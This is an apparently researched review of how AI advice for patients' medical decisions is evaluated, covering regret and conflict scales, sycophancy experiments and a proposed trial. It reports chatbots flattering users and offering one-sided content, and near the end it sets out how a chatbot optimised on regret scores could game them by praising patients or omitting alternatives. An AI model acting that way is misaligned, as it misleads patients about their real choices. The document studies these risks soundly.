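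A simple calculation suggests that testing could explain the whole difference. Suppose that people in either group who had the test averaged 10 for regret, and that those who did not averaged 39. The group averages would be

chatbot: (11 × 10 + 4 × 39) ÷ 15 = 17.7

letter: (1 × 10 + 12 × 39) ÷ 13 = 36.8.

These are almost exactly the trial's results, although the calculation assumes that talking to the chatbot affected regret only through testing. The figures of 10 and 39 are invented to fit, so they don't prove this explanation, but they show that the trial can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of getting a test and a good result. If several people had learned that they carried a dangerous variant, the regret score for the same chatbot might have been much worse.

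It is also unclear what the people in the letter group regretted. Tundealao and colleagues note that some may still have been considering testing. A person who means to book an appointment but hasn't yet may not think she has made a decision. If she fills in the DRS anyway, her plan to have the test may lead her to disagree that she made the right choice.

After trying the chatbot out with patients, the team replaced questions about whether people wanted testing with a statement that it was "highly recommended". They also added an option to take more time, because some early users had found the prototype too forceful. Guidelines advise testing for these patients, so the open recommendation is easy to defend, and the rise in testing from 1 in 13 to 11 in 15 is probably a benefit. But researchers can measure that benefit by counting tests, without asking anyone about regret.

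The trial had only 28 participants. The researchers designed it to test whether a larger trial was feasible, and they have planned one across two health systems.

### How old the tested systems are

These trials tested very different kinds of software. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that the evidence supports cautious interest but not a general claim that AI improves shared decisions. It cites a review of 39 publications whose methods varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

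The software in the trials is also old by the standards of AI. Lin and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, on answers from 2017 and 2018. The Austin patients joined between February 2021 and November 2022, and their predictions also came from well-established statistical methods. The genetic-testing chatbot used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The urogynaecology trial used GPT-4o and enrolled patients in the second half of 2024, but its results did not appear until July 2026.

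Newer language models would probably answer patients' questions more accurately. They may also be more persuasive, so the older trials could underestimate both how much patients learn from chatbots and how much chatbots influence their choices. Other limitations have little to do with the model. A conflict score that is already near zero has little room to fall, and a more accurate prediction of what a man will choose still doesn't tell him whether screening is likely to help him.

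Patients' use of chatbots has changed as well. In the urogynaecology trial, 98.8% of patients had never used one for a medical question. Many patients in a similar group recruited now would probably have asked one about their symptoms before the appointment. If a trial compared a hospital's chatbot with "usual care", some patients in the usual-care group would also be using AI, perhaps a newer model than the one being tested.

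## Experiments on AI advice: agreement, confidence and steering

Outside the clinic, researchers can give volunteers tasks with right answers and compare chatbots that differ only in how readily they agree with the user. This lets them check whether people who feel more confident after AI advice also made better decisions, which few of the trials in patients could do.

### Chatbots that agree too much

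Carol, who believes that knee replacements never fail, might tell a chatbot she is leaning towards surgery and ask what it thinks. A good reply would correct her false belief, while a sycophantic one would call surgery a sensible choice. Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them even when agreement isn't warranted. Researchers measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' actions in a personal conflict, supporting their political views and failing to question how they describe a situation.

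Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers then asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with another person and discuss it with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On a seven-point scale, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right than those who had used the other one (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or do anything else to repair the relationship (0.22 to 0.75).

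Two items on the Decision Regret Scale (DRS) resemble the question about being in the right. They ask whether the decision was right and whether it was wise, and each accounts for 20 of the 100 points. If a sycophantic chatbot moved patients' answers to both items by the same fraction of the scale, average regret would fall by

2 × 20 × (1.03 ÷ 6) = 6.9 points,

more than five times the average reduction with conventional decision aids. A quarrel is very different from a knee operation, and these people answered straight after the conversation instead of months later, so the real effect could be much smaller. But the chatbot could have this effect without improving anyone's decision.

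The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may have come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people doubt themselves.

### Confidence from one-sided examples

A chatbot can make people overconfident through the examples it chooses, even if it doesn't flatter them. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this by giving 557 people a number puzzle. Each participant saw the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and guessed the rule behind them. The rule was only that all three numbers must be even, but a natural guess is that they go up by two. A chatbot then supplied two more sequences, and after each one the participant guessed again and rated how likely the guess was to be correct.

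When the sequences came from a fixed list that did not depend on people's guesses, 29.5% found the rule. When ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the sequences, only 5.9% did, and people's confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic. The fixed-list group had the highest dropout rate, with 16.1% giving no final rating. If all of those people are counted as failures, about a quarter of the group still found the rule.

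The same thing could happen with patients' stories. Suppose a woman considering a knee replacement thinks it equally likely that 90% or 60% of patients like her do well. She tells a chatbot she is leaning towards surgery, and it gives her five true stories of successful operations. If she treats them as a random sample, each story multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% figure by 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. Five stories raise the odds to 7.6 to 1, so she is now 88% sure that the 90% figure is correct. But a chatbot looking for successful operations could have found five whichever figure was correct, so the stories were no evidence for either. Her score on the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) would probably improve, although she has learned nothing about her chances.

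### Comparing a chatbot with no chatbot

An ordinary chatbot can be somewhat sycophantic and still help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave each of 1,510 American adults ten tasks from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or estimating a tax bill. People first said which way they were leaning. Depending on the task, they then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning.

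The table gives effects in standard deviations, compared with deciding alone.

| Measure | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's points that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings | 0.22 smaller | 0.03 smaller |
| Errors, in tasks with a right answer | 0.12 smaller | 0.10 smaller |
| Certainty, in tasks without a right answer | 0.13 higher | 0.20 higher |

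The ordinary chatbot mostly raised points in favour of what people already wanted to do, yet on average it moved them away from their first leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. This probably happened because people had already thought of many of the supporting points, so the few opposing ones had more influence. The result is good evidence against assuming that a sycophantic chatbot will only entrench what a patient already thinks, although none of the tasks was a decision about the participant's own health.

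The results for certainty are less reassuring. Where a task had no right answer, Conlon and Schwardmann could not measure the quality of decisions directly, so they took the rise in certainty as a sign that the ordinary chatbot had helped. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty further, with no sign of being more helpful. It reduced errors by no more than the ordinary chatbot did, and in an analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, it reduced them by only 0.04 standard deviations. A hospital that chose between the two chatbots by how certain patients felt would pick the more sycophantic one.

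The effects are small. On the DCS, where a standard deviation is about 18 points, they would equal about 2 and 4 points. Patients who consult a chatbot repeatedly over several weeks might be affected more, but these experiments tested single conversations.

More confidence can also accompany better decisions. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that summarised people's own notes as they compared two options, then asked what they still needed to know. In two experiments with 54 people each, those who used it made more accurate choices and felt more confident. The assistant offered no opinions or new information, so it had less opportunity to tell people what they wanted to hear.

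### Why a neutral tone is not enough

The content of a chatbot's replies seems to affect people's judgement more than their warmth does. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the share of supporting points predicted people's choices better than flattery did. In a separate experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had much the same effect whether they sounded warm or machine-like. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that one-sided facts made people more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. A hospital that removes compliments from its chatbot could therefore still leave the more important problem, one-sided content, unaddressed.

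Patients may not notice when a chatbot's advice is one-sided. In the same research on overconfidence, people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. So a patient whose chatbot had given her only one side might truthfully report on the DCS that she had enough advice and felt no pressure.

The evidence on whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots is mixed. In an earlier version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again. But participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

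These results may be compatible, because the comparisons differed. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people trusted an objective chatbot less than an ordinary one (average ratings of 3.73 versus 4.26) and were less satisfied with it (3.76 versus 4.41). Their ratings of the ordinary chatbot and more sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. People may like about as much agreement as ordinary chatbots provide. If so, a developer who made a medical chatbot more objective could expect lower satisfaction scores, even if patients made better decisions.

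### How far stated preferences move a recommendation

A chatbot can agree too readily with a patient's plans and still give too little weight to her values. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how four language models changed their treatment recommendations when a patient stated a preference. Basu used two short case descriptions based on notes about patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

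Each model saw each case 13 times, once with no stated preference and 12 times with a different one, such as caring more about quality of life than length of life. The model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive it was from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's measure of sensitivity was

|rating with the preference − rating without it| ÷ 4,

so a change from 3 to 4 counts as 0.25. The table converts the averages back into points.

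| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62.5% |

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, even when those values barely changed the recommendation. Basu warns that this could reassure people without changing the advice they get. A patient who reads "because quality of life matters to you" has good reason to think the recommendation reflects her values, and would probably say so on the DCS. But the model might have made the same recommendation if she had said the opposite.

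The choice of model could affect the advice more than what the patient said. Without any stated preference, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro differed by 1.5 points, more than the average change in any model when the patient stated one. Two patients with the same illness and the same values could therefore get different advice because their hospitals bought different software.

It is harder to judge whether the changes were too small. Basu describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the paper's own formula gives 13% to 27%. Even these percentages understate the changes, because a model that starts at 3 can move only two points in either direction. DeepSeek-R1's average change of 1.1 points was more than half the maximum possible. Preferences also should not always change the advice. Someone with chest discomfort may need urgent tests even if she dislikes aggressive treatment.

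The models also rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked the ratings. With only two cases, the results are best read as a demonstration of the method. All four models now have successors.

Basu also tried six different instructions to improve GPT-5.2's responses. Telling it to score each treatment against several criteria increased the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, but this was only one extra change, because the test used one case and eight relevant preferences. Telling it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its sensitivity. None of the differences was statistically significant.

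### A preference for doing nothing

Language models can also show omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared several models with samples of Americans. In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. Both biases probably came from the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

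If these biases extend to medical advice, omission bias would lower uptake of surgery, vaccines and screening tests. The effect of the tendency to answer "no" would depend on how the patient worded the question. Answering "no" to "Should I have my knee replaced?" would nudge her towards waiting, but the same answer to "Should I put off the operation?" would nudge her towards surgery. The biases may not extend to medical advice, because moral dilemmas are usually about harming one person to help others, whereas a patient mostly weighs risks to herself. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 leaned towards more aggressive treatment in the chest discomfort case, so we can't assume that every model will favour doing less.

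A regret questionnaire might reward omission bias, because people looking back over a short period mostly regret things they have done. If a chatbot persuaded more patients to put off knee replacement, average regret after six months could be lower, even if many of those patients would have been better off having the surgery.

### Blame after following or rejecting advice

Decision justification theory predicts that people will blame themselves less for a bad result if they followed a recommendation. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues that AI advice might not have this effect. A patient who follows software whose reasoning nobody can explain, and then has a bad result, may be unable to justify her decision and may regret it more. Koon does not test this argument.

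In a 2021 study by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who either accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, they were not similarly lenient toward a doctor who rejected it.

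We would expect this result if following advice and keeping to standard care both reduce blame. A doctor who is advised to give standard care has both defences if she accepts the advice and loses both by rejecting it. When the advice is unusual, she has only one defence, whether she accepts or rejects it. The result therefore supports the view that AI advice can serve as a justification, and suggests that it works best when the advice is conventional.

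But blaming a doctor in a story is different from blaming yourself. A patient knows what she hoped for and which doubts she ignored, and she has to live with the result. A closer test would give volunteers the same bad result after they followed or rejected advice from software or a doctor, and then measure their regret.

### When confidence should fall

Advance care planning means deciding which treatments you would want if you became too ill to say. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) developed a website in Taiwan with three AI assistants for this purpose. One asks people about their values, another answers questions using material that doctors have checked, and the third goes through the consequences of each choice. Twelve people tried the website with and without the assistants, in varying order. Eleven preferred having them, and on average people felt that the assistants improved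 their confidence and their knowledge, though the researchers did not test what they knew.

One participant's confidence fell. They said the assistants "made me realize that I didn't fully understand my options", which they found frustrating. This participant and two others said that, without the assistants, they had assumed they understood the material after a quick glance. The participant's earlier confidence therefore seems to have depended on not noticing the gaps in their understanding.

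The DCS would count this as harm. If the participant's answers to the three items about being informed changed from "agree" to "disagree", the total score would rise by 9.4 points, more than enough to offset a modest improvement in another patient. But someone who knows that she doesn't understand resuscitation has a reason to ask about it before signing a legal document, which she wouldn't have if she wrongly thought she understood it.

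Lower confidence is an improvement only if it is accurate and the person has a chance to learn more. A chatbot that made everyone doubt themselves would be no better than one that reassured everyone. Hsu and colleagues suggest that assistants show more empathy to reduce frustration. That could keep people from giving up, but it would remove a useful warning if it soothed them until they stopped asking questions.

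Another participant learned from the website that resuscitation fails more often than it succeeds, and switched from accepting all the treatments to refusing them all. Better information may have changed this choice, but the treatments also included antibiotics for severe infections and tube feeding, and a low success rate for resuscitation is no reason to refuse those. The participant had also read other answers and may have had good reasons, but confirming this would require asking about each treatment separately.

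In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that made the decisions itself. Fifteen people in Singapore told the agent about their preferences and considered five situations in which their heart might stop, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. The agent's choice about resuscitation matched the person's own 86.7% of the time.

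Human relatives get patients' wishes wrong about a third of the time, according to research cited by Sim and colleagues. The agent appears to do better, but the comparison isn't fair because it had just heard from the people whose choices it was predicting. Choices in some of the situations were also easy to predict. If most people want resuscitation after a treatable infection and refuse it when they have weeks to live, a simple rule could do well without any information about the individual. People with unusual wishes are harder to predict, and 15 participants are too few to show how well the agent represents them.

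Sim and colleagues also discuss research suggesting that people may like to delegate sensitive decisions to AI because it acts as an "emotional buffer". A son who lets an AI agent refuse resuscitation for his father might regret the decision less than if he had made it himself, but his lower regret would not be evidence of whether his father would have agreed.

### Members of the public with medical scenarios

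Access to an accurate chatbot doesn't guarantee a better decision. Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial of 1,298 people, reported in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Participants read medical scenarios, then tried to identify the likely condition and choose what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the rest used any source they liked.

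| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the comparison group on either measure. This was partly because users often left out important details, and sometimes didn't include a relevant condition in their answer even though the model had suggested it. A test of the software alone would have missed both problems. The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the gap could be smaller now.

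Doctors agreed on the answers to these scenarios. A preference-sensitive decision, such as choosing between surgery and exercise, could be harder for a chatbot to support, because the patient has to explain her values as well as her symptoms, and no doctor can judge her final choice right or wrong.

Volunteers in a hypothetical scenario also differ from patients. They have no pain, nobody depends on them to make a good choice, and they usually can't check the advice with a surgeon who has examined them. Some may follow a chatbot because little is at stake, whereas a patient facing an operation might question it more carefully. But a frightened patient might be easier to reassure. Cheng and colleagues made their main experiment more realistic by using conflicts from people's own lives, but they measured whether people intended to apologise, not whether they did. In the Australian breast screening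 trial, women's intentions poorly predicted what they later did.

Regret is particularly hard to study with hypothetical decisions. A volunteer who is told that her imaginary knee replacement has failed can only predict how much she would regret it, and people tend to expect more regret than they later feel. She also hasn't had a year of living with the new knee, in which she might get used to it or persuade herself that she chose well.

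## Which outcomes an evaluation of AI advice should measure

Researchers can measure regret properly only by following real patients after real decisions. They would still need to decide whether to judge the advice by it, and the main international standards for decision aids do not include regret as a core outcome.

The standards come from the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, a group of researchers, clinicians and others interested in decision aids. In *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids*, Sepucha, Borkhoff and colleagues (2013) divide what evaluators should measure into the quality of the decision-making process and decision quality, which depends on what the patient knows and whether the option she receives fits her goals. They also counted how many of 86 decision aid trials had measured each part.

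| Part | What evaluators should measure | Times measured |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Recognising that there is a decision to make | 13 |
| Process | Feeling informed about the options | 55 |
| Process | Feeling clear about what matters most | 56 |
| Process | Discussing goals with the clinician | 8 |
| Process | Being involved in the decision | 33 |
| Decision quality | Knowledge, tested with questions of fact | 59 |
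| Decision quality | Match between the option and what matters to the patient | 13 |

No trial measured everything on this list. The two most common process measures came mainly from the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), so they recorded only how informed and clear patients felt. *Appraisal of primary outcome measures used in trials of patient decision support* (2008) found that in 18 of an older set of 35 trials, the main outcome was which option people chose or preferred, which can't show whether the choice was good.

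Sepucha and colleagues mention regret both as an outcome that researchers have used, along with others such as satisfaction, and as a possible harm that evaluators might need to look for. They also describe a disagreement about timing. Elwyn and Miron-Shatz (2010) argue that researchers should assess the decision process before and immediately after the patient uses the aid, because hindsight distorts later answers. Others reply that patients keep reinterpreting a decision after making it, so researchers also need to measure regret later. Both can be right if researchers treat the later score as a measure of how patients feel about the decision rather than how well they made it.

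According to the IPDAS Collaboration's *IPDAS 2005* (2005), decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another, so software that recommends an option does not fit the group's original description of a decision aid. The measures above still make sense for a recommendation because they concern the patient's decision, not the design of the tool. *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) lists seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid, 10 that are necessary to reduce biased decisions, and 54 that might improve its quality.

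### How a decision quality instrument works

A decision quality instrument is a questionnaire about one particular decision. *Decision quality instrument for treatment of hip and knee osteoarthritis* (Sepucha, Stacey and colleagues, 2011) tested one that takes about four and a half minutes to complete. It has eight scored factual questions, such as how many of 100 people have less pain when walking after a joint replacement. The patient also rates, from 0 to 10, seven goals and concerns, including relieving pain and avoiding surgery.

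The knowledge score is the percentage of correct answers. To judge the match, the researchers used logistic regression to predict each patient's chance of having surgery from her goals, her joint and a few other characteristics. A patient counts as matched if her predicted chance was more than 50% and she had surgery, or if it was 50% or less and she didn't.

In the formula, each extra point for avoiding surgery multiplies the odds of surgery by 0.81. Suppose Ruth rates avoiding surgery at 2, and the formula gives her a 75% chance of surgery, or odds of 3 to 1. Another patient is identical except that she rates it at 8. Her odds are

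3 × 0.81⁶ = 0.85 to 1,

which is a 46% chance. Surgery would count as a match for Ruth but not for the other patient.

By this test, 73% of patients had received a matching treatment. But a formula that predicted surgery for everyone would have matched 62%, because that share of patients had surgery. The actual formula is also derived from the treatments patients received, whether or not those treatments suited them. If surgeons had often operated on people who would have been happier with exercise, the formula would tend to predict surgery for similar people.

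### Preferences that the adviser has shaped

In their Danish trial, Pedersen and colleagues checked whether patients received the treatment they preferred after the consultation. An AI adviser that talked every patient into surgery would score perfectly on this measure if they all had the operation.

Recording patients' values before they receive any advice reduces this problem, but preferences can change with information and experience, as Sepucha and colleagues note. Someone who has never heard that a new joint can become infected can't say how much she would mind the risk. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same basic facts, ask what matters to them, and only then give one group the advice.

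Even then, the adviser can score well by repeating patients' answers back to them. *Clarifying Values*, a review of exercises that help people work out what matters to them, found that these increase values congruence and decrease decisional conflict. Methods that formally compare the options against a person's stated values seemed to do best, but the review notes that this may be because they show people which option fits their answers. A chatbot could ask Carol five questions about her knee, tell her that surgery fits her answers, and score well when she chooses it. If none of the questions was about the husband she cares for, her choice would count as congruent even though it was wrong for her.

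Congruence is worth measuring despite these problems, because conflict scores don't always reflect it. *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* describes an exercise that improved values congruence without reducing decisional conflict among people imagining a choice between surgery and a precise form of radiotherapy. The researchers devised their measure of congruence after collecting the data, so another study needs to confirm the result.

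### Where to draw the line

Researchers also have to decide how much a patient must know to count as informed. Sepucha and colleagues suggest a threshold of 68%, the average score of patients who had just used a decision aid. If scores follow a bell curve, about half of these patients and about a quarter of the clinicians in the study, who averaged 78%, would fall below it.

Small differences in wording can also change who counts as informed. Pedersen and colleagues required more than 60% on a five-question test, which means four correct answers. The protocol for a German trial, *An individualized decision aid for physicians and patients for total knee replacement*, requires 60% or more, which means three. A patient with three correct answers would therefore count as informed in the German trial but not in Pedersen's Danish study. A patient can also pass without knowing the fact that matters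 most to her. Carol, for example, could answer all five questions correctly without learning that she won't be able to lift her husband for weeks.

The combined score also depends on scoring decisions that are not visible in the result. The Danish trial counted patients who were unsure which treatment they preferred, about one in seven, as mismatched whatever they received. Some older trials did not check the match and counted a choice as good if the patient passed a knowledge test, had a clear intention and scored 25 or less on the DCS subscale for unclear values. A chatbot could raise that score just by making patients feel clearer, although the score is supposed to measure the quality of the choice.

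Dowie, Kaltoft and Rajput (2020), in *Measures of Decision Aid Quality Are Preference-Sensitive and Interest-Conflicted*, argue that all measures of decision aid quality reflect the preferences of their designers. They also point out that the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS) gives a worse score to an aid that honestly presents evenly balanced options. If surgery and exercise would suit a patient about equally well, she ought to find the decision difficult, but three of the 16 items give a better score if she feels certain. In 20 trials that reported every subscale, the average uncertainty score among people who had used an aid was 46% higher than the average of the other four subscales.

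Dowie and colleagues' criticism of the DCS is convincing, but their remedy is less so. They would judge a tool immediately after use and exclude regret, the match with values and any test of knowledge. These criteria suit the tools they favour, which calculate the expected value of each option. Without a knowledge test, though, researchers could not distinguish Carol's confidence from that of someone who understood the operation. Researchers can make a cut-off less arbitrary by fixing it in advance, reporting the full range of scores and checking whether a different cut-off changes the conclusion.

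### Reporting guidelines for AI studies

The main checklists for AI research in medicine cover how to describe a study more than which outcomes to choose. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state which version of the software they tested, explain how its output contributed to decisions, and report any analysis of its errors. None of the 14 items is about patient-reported outcomes. A separate extension, CONSORT-PRO, covers how to report such outcomes in trials that include them, so a trial that measured only regret could comply with both.

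*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* examined 65 AI trials and found that the median trial met 90% of the CONSORT-AI items. But researchers often left out the algorithm version, a serious omission for chatbots that change every few months.

DECIDE-AI is a checklist for early studies of AI decision support in clinical use. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. One of the first items in the checklist, reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, is to describe the system's intended impact, including on patient outcomes. Researchers can describe an intended impact without measuring it. Basu followed DECIDE-AI in testing language models on written cases rather than patients.

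*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist for studies of chatbots that give health advice. The topics of its 12 items include the model, the prompts and how researchers judged the answers. CHART does not apply to randomised trials or to studies that follow patients over time, which are the designs that could measure regret. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, researchers used CHART to report how they rated chatbots' answers for safety, accuracy and empathy. They enrolled no patients and warn against reading the ratings as evidence of patient outcomes.

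A core outcome set, an agreed list of the minimum that every trial in a field should measure, would fill this gap. Shepherd, Wood and colleagues produced one for tools that help relatives decide whether someone who can't consent should join a trial (*Development of a core outcome set for the evaluation of interventions*, 2021). Participants could drop outcomes they thought unimportant, but they kept 28 of the 37 they considered. A list for AI advice would need to be much shorter for researchers to use it routinely.

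### Regulation and benchmarks

Medical device law does not settle which outcomes to measure either. A 2016 US law exempts some decision software from medical device regulation if it supports health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations, but software that advises patients directly does not qualify. In the European Union, manufacturers of medical software must show a clinical benefit, which the Medical Device Regulation defines as a positive effect on health, patient management or public health. A patient-reported outcome could help to show this, but neither law requires a measure of regret or decision quality. Whether either law applies also depends on what the manufacturer intends the software to do, so a general-purpose chatbot may fall outside both even if many patients ask it about surgery.

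Developers mostly use benchmarks to test language models on health, and the best-known ones score answers without tracking anyone's decisions. MedQA uses multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations, and an AI grader checks each reply against criteria that doctors wrote. Some criteria reward a model for asking about missing details or admitting uncertainty, which should help patients decide, but no patient reads the reply and chooses a treatment. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, people using a chatbot did much worse than the chatbot alone, which suggests that testing a model without users can miss a lot.

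Basu's test comes closer, because it checks whether advice changes when a patient's values change. It responds to a symposium on responsible AI in health care that proposed labels disclosing a model's default values, as food labels list nutrients. One label per model might not be enough, because Basu found that when no preference was stated, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendation 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. Even an accurate label would not show what patients did with the advice.

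### The case for keeping regret

An evaluation that ignored regret would miss one of the harms of bad advice. Measuring regret can also help researchers find other harms they hadn't thought to look for. For example, if several patients strongly regret following a chatbot's advice, researchers can read their conversations and may find that the chatbot described recovery as easier than it is.

The Decision Regret Scale (DRS) also takes researchers less work to prepare, because its five items suit almost any decision. To develop the hip and knee instrument, researchers had to review the evidence, run focus groups and ask 88 patients and 51 clinical experts to rate possible facts and goals. They would have to repeat much of this work for each new decision. The DRS saves patients little time, since the hip and knee instrument takes only a few minutes.

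There is some evidence that regret is related to the match between treatment and goals. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, 68% of matched patients said they would definitely make the same decision again, compared with 52% of the others. We can use these figures to estimate how much a patient's answer tells us. Overall, 27% of patients were mismatched. Among those who would definitely choose the same again, the share was

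(0.27 × 0.52) ÷ (0.27 × 0.52 + 0.73 × 0.68) = 22%.

Among everyone else it was 36%. A patient with doubts is therefore somewhat more likely to have had the wrong treatment, but the absence of doubts is only slightly reassuring. The connection may be even weaker than this, because patients rated their goals about a year after deciding and may have adjusted them to fit their choice.

These figures support using regret as a warning sign. Researchers would report how many patients have high regret scores and investigate why, but would not treat low scores as evidence that the AI's advice was good.

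### Two advisers and 100 patients

Using average regret as a target is much riskier. Suppose that 100 patients are choosing between knee surgery and exercise. A candid adviser explains the risks, asks what matters to each patient and tells her when the choice is close. A reassuring adviser finds out which option each patient is leaning towards and gives her good reasons to be happy with it. The table shows what would happen if each adviser saw the same 100 patients.

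| Result | Candid adviser | Reassuring adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Informed, and the treatment fits her values | 60 | 35 |
| Not informed, but the treatment fits | 20 | 30 |
| Treatment does not fit | 20 | 35 |
| Average regret if the treatment fits | 15 | 10 |
| Average regret if it does not | 30 | 25 |
| Average regret overall | 18.0 | 15.25 |

The reassuring adviser produces 25 fewer informed, values-congruent choices but has the better regret score. With either adviser, regret is 15 points higher among patients whose treatment doesn't fit their values. Regret therefore tells us something about individual patients, but ranking the two advisers by regret puts them in the wrong order.

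This happens because the 15 additional poor matches raise average regret by 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 points, while reassurance lowers every patient's score by 5 points, or one step on one item. Any reassurance that lowered scores by more than 2.25 points per patient would hide the worse decisions.

### Selecting or training software on regret

A developer who chose between these advisers by average regret would release the reassuring one. With only 100 patients per adviser, chance could easily produce or hide a 2.75-point gap. A company with a million users could detect the gap reliably and keep choosing whichever version scored slightly better.

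The candid adviser could lower its patients' average regret score more by influencing their answers than by improving its advice. Even if it could eliminate all 20 of its poor matches, the average would fall by only 3 points. Persuading every patient to move one answer one step toward less regret would lower it by 5 points and would be much easier.

Training a model on the regret score could influence its advice more than selecting models by that score. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a numerical reward for each reply or conversation and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more common. Since regret takes months to measure, the developer would probably train a second model to predict it from the conversation, or use the patient's confidence at the end as a substitute. The adviser would then learn whatever earns a better reward. It might praise the patient's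 reasoning, leave out an alternative she hadn't heard of, or favour putting off surgery because patients tend to regret inaction less in the short term. If the chatbot stayed in touch, it could also improve her score without affecting the decision, by reminding her why she had chosen well just before the questionnaire arrived.

Nobody at the company would need to intend this. None of the AI systems in the trials described earlier seems to have learned from regret scores, so the prediction is untested. In a close precedent, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. The company said that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

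Other outcomes can also become unreliable measures when developers optimize a chatbot for them. The chatbot could teach patients the answers to a five-question knowledge test, or influence how they describe their values so that its recommendation fits. Knowledge is harder to fake because the answers are facts, and evaluators can keep some questions secret from the developer. Having people outside the company choose the outcomes and run the final test also helps.

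### A trial that could separate reassurance from better decisions

In a hypothetical trial proposed here, researchers would recruit patients who are medically suited to either knee replacement or exercise and have not yet decided between them. They would randomly assign each patient to receive information alone or the same information plus an AI recommendation.

| Stage | Information alone | Information plus recommendation |
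|---|---|---|
| Before random assignment | Patient reads the facts, rates what matters to her and says which way she is leaning | Same |
| Advice | Software calculates a recommendation and stores it unseen | Software calculates a recommendation and shows it |
| Before choosing | Patient completes the DCS, then a knowledge test | Same |
| Choice | Researchers record her choice before and after she sees the surgeon | Same |
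| 3, 12 and 24 months after the choice | Patient completes the DRS; researchers record her treatment and test her walking | Same |

Patients complete the DCS before the knowledge test because difficult questions could make them less confident. Follow-up is timed from the choice of treatment, not from the operation, so that patients who choose exercise answer at the same times as those who have surgery. The staff who test walking would not know which group a patient was in.

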